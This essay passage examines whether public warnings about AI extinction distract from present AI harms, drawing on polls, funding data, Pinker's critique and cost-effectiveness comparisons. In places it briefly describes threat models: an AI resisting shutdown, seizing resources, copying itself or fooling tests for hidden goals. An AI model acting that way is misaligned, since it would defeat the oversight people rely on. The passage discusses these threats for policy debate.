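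The result fits the later view of Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of AI risk probabilities discussed earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him admitting that he had been wrong to think attention to one AI risk would distract from others, a view he had abandoned before the paper appeared. He distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought the distraction had not occurred in either case. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

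### What happened after extinction became news

The risk of human extinction from AI became a major news story in the spring of 2023. Thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and leading researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. If this news had drawn attention away from AI's present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen.

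Attention to other AI risks mostly rose. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher afterwards than in the months before, although searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. In a regression that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with fewer searches for "copyright" but more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other associations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

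Funding for work on AI's present effects also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on these effects.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Buolamwini, who had warned about legislators' attention that month, called the order quite comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

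These comparisons can't show how much attention present harms would have received without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, and present harms might have gained even more attention without that talk. But the evidence is enough to reject the strong version of the distraction claim, that people stop paying attention to present harms once extinction is in the news.

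Recent polls also show two worries growing together. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Worry may have spread from one danger to the other, but both worries could also have grown because AI became more capable.

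In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a very similar resignation post in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes this to existing anger about data centres. In one poll, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. If that explanation is right, a present harm helped to draw attention to a speculative threat. Lichtenberg also points out that a belief can spread simply because people keep seeing others express it, so the size of the audience is not evidence that the warning was correct.

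Later that month, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that people were still concerned about jobs too.

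### Which AI harms move people

Campaigners need to know which concerns lead people to act so they can choose what to put in a leaflet. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

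Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

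Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy. They take extinction seriously and want to find a better way to win support for regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make that theme look weak. However, choosing a message in a survey differs from signing a petition or calling a representative. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation.

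This method requires one message to come last, whereas Hoes and Gilardi let people give high ratings to everything. The two results are therefore compatible. People can worry about extinction and unemployment at the same time, but a campaign with room for one message will probably reach more of them by talking about unemployment.

Searches for "AI regulation" fit this finding. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, they stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the first international summit on AI safety, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. Campaigners who want rules against AI takeover may therefore benefit from attention to present harms, if the resulting rules also cover takeover.

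### Competition for places on an agenda

Threats compete most clearly for places on a fixed agenda. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do handle them, but the summit still gave present harms less time than it could have.

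In a legislature, the effect depends on whether the time set aside for AI is fixed. Suppose a parliament has 100 sitting days and spends two of them on AI, both on present harms. After warnings about extinction, its leaders decide to spend ten days on AI, five on extinction and five on present harms. Present harms from AI gain three days, while subjects such as climate change, pandemics and housing lose a total of eight.

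The distraction claim would be false in that parliament, but talk of extinction from AI would still have taken time from other serious problems. If AI had still been given only two days, the claim would be true, because present harms would have lost one of those days. Counting hearings and debates by subject over several years would show which case is closer to reality. Opinion polls wouldn't show this, because voters could worry more about all these problems while the number of sitting days stayed the same.

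The pandemic suggests that competition between separate subjects is a more serious concern than competition between risks within one subject. COVID-19 pushed climate change out of the news even though most people remained as worried about it as before. Within AI, interest in extinction and in present harms has mostly grown together since 2023. A minister who gives a speech on AI takeover is therefore unlikely to make the public care less about biased algorithms, but should still consider what subject the speech would otherwise have covered.

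## The argument for putting present problems first

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, identify two main objections in the editorial. The first is that talk of an all-powerful technology encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about which risks matter.

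Other critics accuse those executives of doing this on purpose. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on the harms of AI, has called the warnings a diversion tactic by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says company leaders market unreliable products as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

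Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in a 2024 interview that AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity and that concentrating on this risk took attention from "things that are really important right now".

David Thorstad, who challenged the arithmetic of future lives, is more concerned about funding. On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, Thorstad said that movements such as effective altruism had shifted hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from saving lives at $5,000 each to paying high salaries for AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's cut in support for GiveWell suggests a smaller figure, at most $250 million a year. Thorstad also complained that "AI safety" had come to mean safety from extinction, making it harder to raise money for work on other dangers, such as military uses of AI.

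The dispute intensified in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. On the same day, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that recent reports of AI's destructive power justified both fear and aggressive regulation. Both articles appeared in left-wing American publications, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines.

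Some critics object only to the balance of attention between extinction and more immediate risks. Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction would miss the risk of economic and social upheaval. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, interviewed by Mills (2026) for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse but wanted more discussion of policies that would encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

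### Pinker on false alarms

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues against a much wider range of warnings. In a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argues that false alarms about catastrophes can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Great powers also refuse to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, partly to deter other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism.

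In all three cases the danger came from a military response. A research grant can't do comparable damage if the threat turns out to be imaginary, but a government that rushed to build powerful AI because it feared a rival's progress could repeat the mistake of the missile gap. An arms race could raise the risk it was supposed to reduce, so Price's reply to *Nature*, that wrongly dismissing extinction would be worse than wrongly acting on it, is a poor defence of one.

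Pinker's main example of wasted effort is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. That is the right comparison, though places that prepared less may have depended less on old software or benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

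A precaution can also be reasonable even if the disaster never comes. If there had been a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 trillion, and the repairs would have prevented the whole loss, they would have been worth

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

To call the spending a mistake, one has to show that people could have known beforehand that the danger was smaller than this.

Pinker also worries that constant warnings make people give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. But the survey doesn't show that the warnings caused this attitude, because people who already distrusted society might have been more likely to believe that it would collapse.

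Pinker's essay describes climate change and nuclear war as real, unsolved threats but compares AI takeover to Y2K. He gives two reasons: an AI system that people designed need not have the desire to dominate that evolution gave humans, and people clever enough to build such a system would test it before giving it control. The first reason doesn't rule out a takeover, because a system with almost any goal might resist being shut down or try to gain resources to achieve it. The second holds only if tests would reveal the problem and companies in a race would wait for the results.

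Pinker's essay leaves pandemics off its list of unmistakable threats. It comes closest when it mentions teenagers brewing a genocidal virus, alongside robots that enslave us. COVID-19 arrived less than two years later. Others neglected pandemics too. Posner set natural ones aside in 2004, and British officials paused pandemic planning to prepare for Brexit. Pandemics had a long record, though, so neglecting them meant failing to act on good evidence. This shows that people are bad at judging which problems are remote, but it doesn't make AI takeover more likely.

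Pinker's recent writing puts more weight on the dangers of AI. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) accepts that they are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive, and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. The blogger Scott Alexander remains critical, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) he calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

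### How well the distraction claim holds up

Swoboda and colleagues wanted to give the critics' arguments a more careful hearing than they usually get in the press, so they rewrote them as premises and conclusions. In their version of the distraction claim, talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
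- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A second premise states that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives in other industries have long been prominent in debates about risk too, usually playing the risks down, as tobacco companies did. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic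 risks from the largest AI models.

They conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported", though they accept that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. His affiliation, which the paper discloses, is a good reason to check their evidence. Some of it is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

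Much of the evidence is the same search trends, grants and executive order described in the previous section, so it isn't independent confirmation. To cast doubt on the third effect, they also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company could easily silence its employees while its chief executive publicly warned of extinction. Since the heads of three AI companies warned of existential risk in September 2026, it has become harder to deny that companies sometimes direct attention to future dangers.

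But it doesn't follow that these warnings took attention from present harms. Lennard's own examples, bans on AI in classrooms and opposition to data centres, were gaining support at the time. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about present harms.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to the separate accusation about motives. Alexander argues that several AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

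This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the AI industry invented the danger. It doesn't answer Lennard, who writes that the warnings are a convenient way to avoid known harms whatever the executives believe. Even sincere warnings can take front-page coverage away from other subjects. And because a warning made cynically can still be true, a ministry can learn very little from the executives' motives about how to divide its budget.

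### A stronger argument that covers every risk

The critics could make a better case without mentioning motives, and it would apply to engineered germs and supervolcanoes as well as AI:

1. Money, skilled people and political time are scarce.
2. Effort on speculative threats comes partly out of effort on present problems.
3. A unit of effort does more good on present problems.
4. No other reason outweighs this.

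It follows that people should move effort from speculative threats to present problems.

The first premise is true, but scarcity doesn't mean that the two kinds of work compete mainly with each other. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, estimated that funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024, while private investors put about $150 billion into AI. Campaigners against biased algorithms who want more money could ask for a 0.125% tax on that investment, which would raise more than the whole AI safety budget.

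The second premise is true in some cases. Open Philanthropy probably moved some money from global health to catastrophic risks. But other priorities also crowd out work on catastrophic risks. Brexit planning took staff away from pandemic work, and the MacArthur Foundation moved money from nuclear risk to other causes.

The argument does not depend on its second premise, that work on speculative threats distracts from present problems. Even if a grant for AI safety takes nothing from malaria charities, it has an opportunity cost, because the money could have bought bed nets. Critics need the premise only to claim that work on speculative threats leaves people with present problems worse off.

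The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise. The table compares estimates from earlier sections, counting only people now alive. For the estimates from Tarsney and Jones, extinction is counted as 8 billion deaths.

| Source of the estimate | What the money would do | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Figure cited by Tarsney | $100 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point | $1,250 |
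| GiveWell | Bed nets against malaria | About $5,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, favourable | $400 billion lowers the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.5 points | $16,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion lowers the risk of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 points | $80,000 |
| Jones | $29 trillion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 points | $1.45 million |

Bed nets do better than three of the four estimates for catastrophic risks and worse than the fourth. Those estimates differ by more than a thousandfold, and none was based on measuring how much a programme had reduced the risk. Nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, but accounting for this changes the comparison by at most about a factor of two.

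The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven for a funder who counts only the living. The estimate for nets is much better supported than the others, and a funder who discounts rough estimates as Karnofsky recommends would probably choose nets. Because returns diminish, the premise could also stop being true as money moved to present problems. So even if the argument is sound, it would support cutting the budget for speculative threats but not necessarily eliminating it.

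"Present problems" can also mean different things. Thorstad compares AI safety with saving a life for $5,000, while Gebru and Mollick compare extinction from AI with its other harms. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's comparison should give to a malaria charity, because nobody has shown that work on biased algorithms or job losses does as much good per dollar as bed nets. The low cost of saving a child from malaria is therefore not a reason to move money from one part of AI policy to another.

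Anyone who gives future generations full weight and thinks that the danger will pass should reject the fourth premise, because preventing extinction would then be worth far more than the table suggests. Urgency could also count against the premise. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks whether extinction from AI was as pressing as a continuing pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. It argues that the company leaders who had signed a statement about extinction should have shut down their data centres if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone.

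That is a fair challenge to the company leaders, and it has become more pointed. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. But someone could believe that existing systems are harmless and still think work on later ones is urgent, if that work takes years to complete.

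Several organisations take a more moderate position. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, because resources are limited, but also learn about the existential ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus. Both positions allow substantial funding for research on AI takeover.

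### Moral reasons that don't depend on expected loss

Many people would put present problems first even if the third premise were false, partly because the victims are real people who need help now. After the 2023 letter calling for a pause, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell, cited above) objected that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

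Philosophers disagree about whether many small claims can outweigh one large claim. Bed nets lower a child's chance of dying by about 0.55 percentage points a year. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their package would lower each person's chance of dying by about 0.06 points over ten years. A child's claim to a net is therefore about nine times as strong as any one person's claim to the package. If many small claims can't outweigh a larger one, the child should come first, even though the package would affect 8 billion people.

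But extinction would kill people who are alive now, including children who sleep under nets. If Hubinger's estimate were right, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower everyone's chance of dying by at least one percentage point, more than a net does for a child in a year. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the same programme would lower it by only 0.04 points. So people who put present problems first still have to consider how likely extinction is, which forecasters dispute.

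The appeal to identifiable victims also supports less than it seems. A doctor treating a sick child knows who will benefit, but a charity that hands out 1,000 bed nets never learns which five or six of the children who receive them would have died without them. If only identifiable victims had a special claim, treatment would take priority over nearly all prevention, including vaccines and flood barriers.

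Another reason to put present problems first is justice. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the harms of AI as resulting from "the acts of people and corporations". If a company's software wrongly denies someone a job or a loan, the company owes that person a remedy. It can't excuse itself by giving the money to a malaria charity, even if the charity would do more good with it.

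This duty falls on whoever caused or permitted the harm. A government that uses a biased system has to fix it, but a foundation that had no part in it has no similar obligation. The same principle applies to dangerous AI, since a company that exposes everyone to a risk of death without their consent wrongs them even if the disaster never happens. Thorstad does not rest his case on justice, and he doubts that duties to repair present injustice override every duty to the future.

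A third moral objection concerns who sets the terms of the debate. Ball argues that the AI industry has done so, and that the best reply to its warnings is to challenge its framing of the subject rather than dispute its probabilities. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars thought that technology companies, the media and science fiction dominated stories about AI, and they wanted more stories about everyday uses and about people who are usually left out. Chubb and colleagues did not check these views against the stories themselves.

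It is reasonable to want more people to help decide which risks to accept, especially when the companies creating the risks are so influential. But a fairer process might not put present problems first. In the polls described earlier, most Americans were worried about AI threatening human survival, although they cared more about jobs and about people misusing AI. The objection therefore supports changing who sets priorities, but it doesn't establish what those priorities should be.

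### Whether fixing present harms also prevents disaster

The choice would be much easier if work on present harms also lowered the risk of extinction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI already in use could make existential catastrophes more likely, even if it never becomes superintelligent. For example, it could spread false information during a crisis between nuclear powers. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

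Some critics go further and say that this makes separate work on AI takeover largely unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. The critics reason that AI can cause extinction only if people make mistakes, such as careless design, blind trust, weak regulation or malicious use. Society already has good reasons to prevent those mistakes, and doing so would also prevent extinction, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence.

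The last step is the weakest. Suppose that ordinary safeguards would remove half of the 0.38% risk of extinction from AI that superforecasters estimated. The remaining 0.19% would mean 15 million expected deaths among people now alive, and more specific research might be the best way to reduce it. Researchers may also have to study extreme scenarios to learn which mistakes are the most dangerous, but they would leave those scenarios aside if they followed the argument.

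Swoboda and colleagues also question whether human frailty is always to blame. Several teams could each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combined their results. If a defender called the failure to foresee this a human weakness too, every technological disaster would count as human frailty, and the advice to prevent frailty would no longer give any practical guidance.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of AI risk probabilities, make a more practical case for resilience. They recommend strengthening defences that would be useful under many forecasts, including computer security, protection for whistleblowers and better reporting of AI failures. Governments could adopt these measures without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. The table gives a rough judgement of how much these and some more specific measures would help with each kind of danger.

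| Measure | Present harms of AI | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting failures and protecting whistleblowers | Helps | Helps if smaller failures come first |
| Stronger computer security | Helps against fraud and theft | Makes it harder for an AI system to copy itself or seize resources |
| Holding companies liable under existing laws | Helps if victims can show who harmed them | Encourages care, but no court could award damages after extinction |
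| Removing bias from training data | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Encouraging companies to keep workers | Helps | Hardly helps |
| Tests for hidden goals | Helps a little | Helps if the system can't fool them |
| Limits on training more powerful systems | Does little about systems already in use | Helps if countries enforce them |

The measures at the top of the table are the easiest to justify, because they don't require anyone to choose between the two agendas. The rest compete for money and staff. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

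Sometimes the two agendas conflict directly. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers avoiding mistakes. People who expect an AI takeover often want fewer organisations to build such systems, since a single uncontrolled system might cause a disaster. Better incident reporting would not settle this disagreement, which depends on whether society could recover from the first serious failure.

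Campaigners have still found some common ground. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that might escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to lobby for "self-serving regulation". The first charge is typical of people who fear extinction, and the second is close to Gebru's complaint about regulatory capture. Pinker signed the statement, as did Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The statement proposes no law or budget, so its signatories did not have to agree on whether to restrict the most powerful systems or how much to spend on preventing a takeover.
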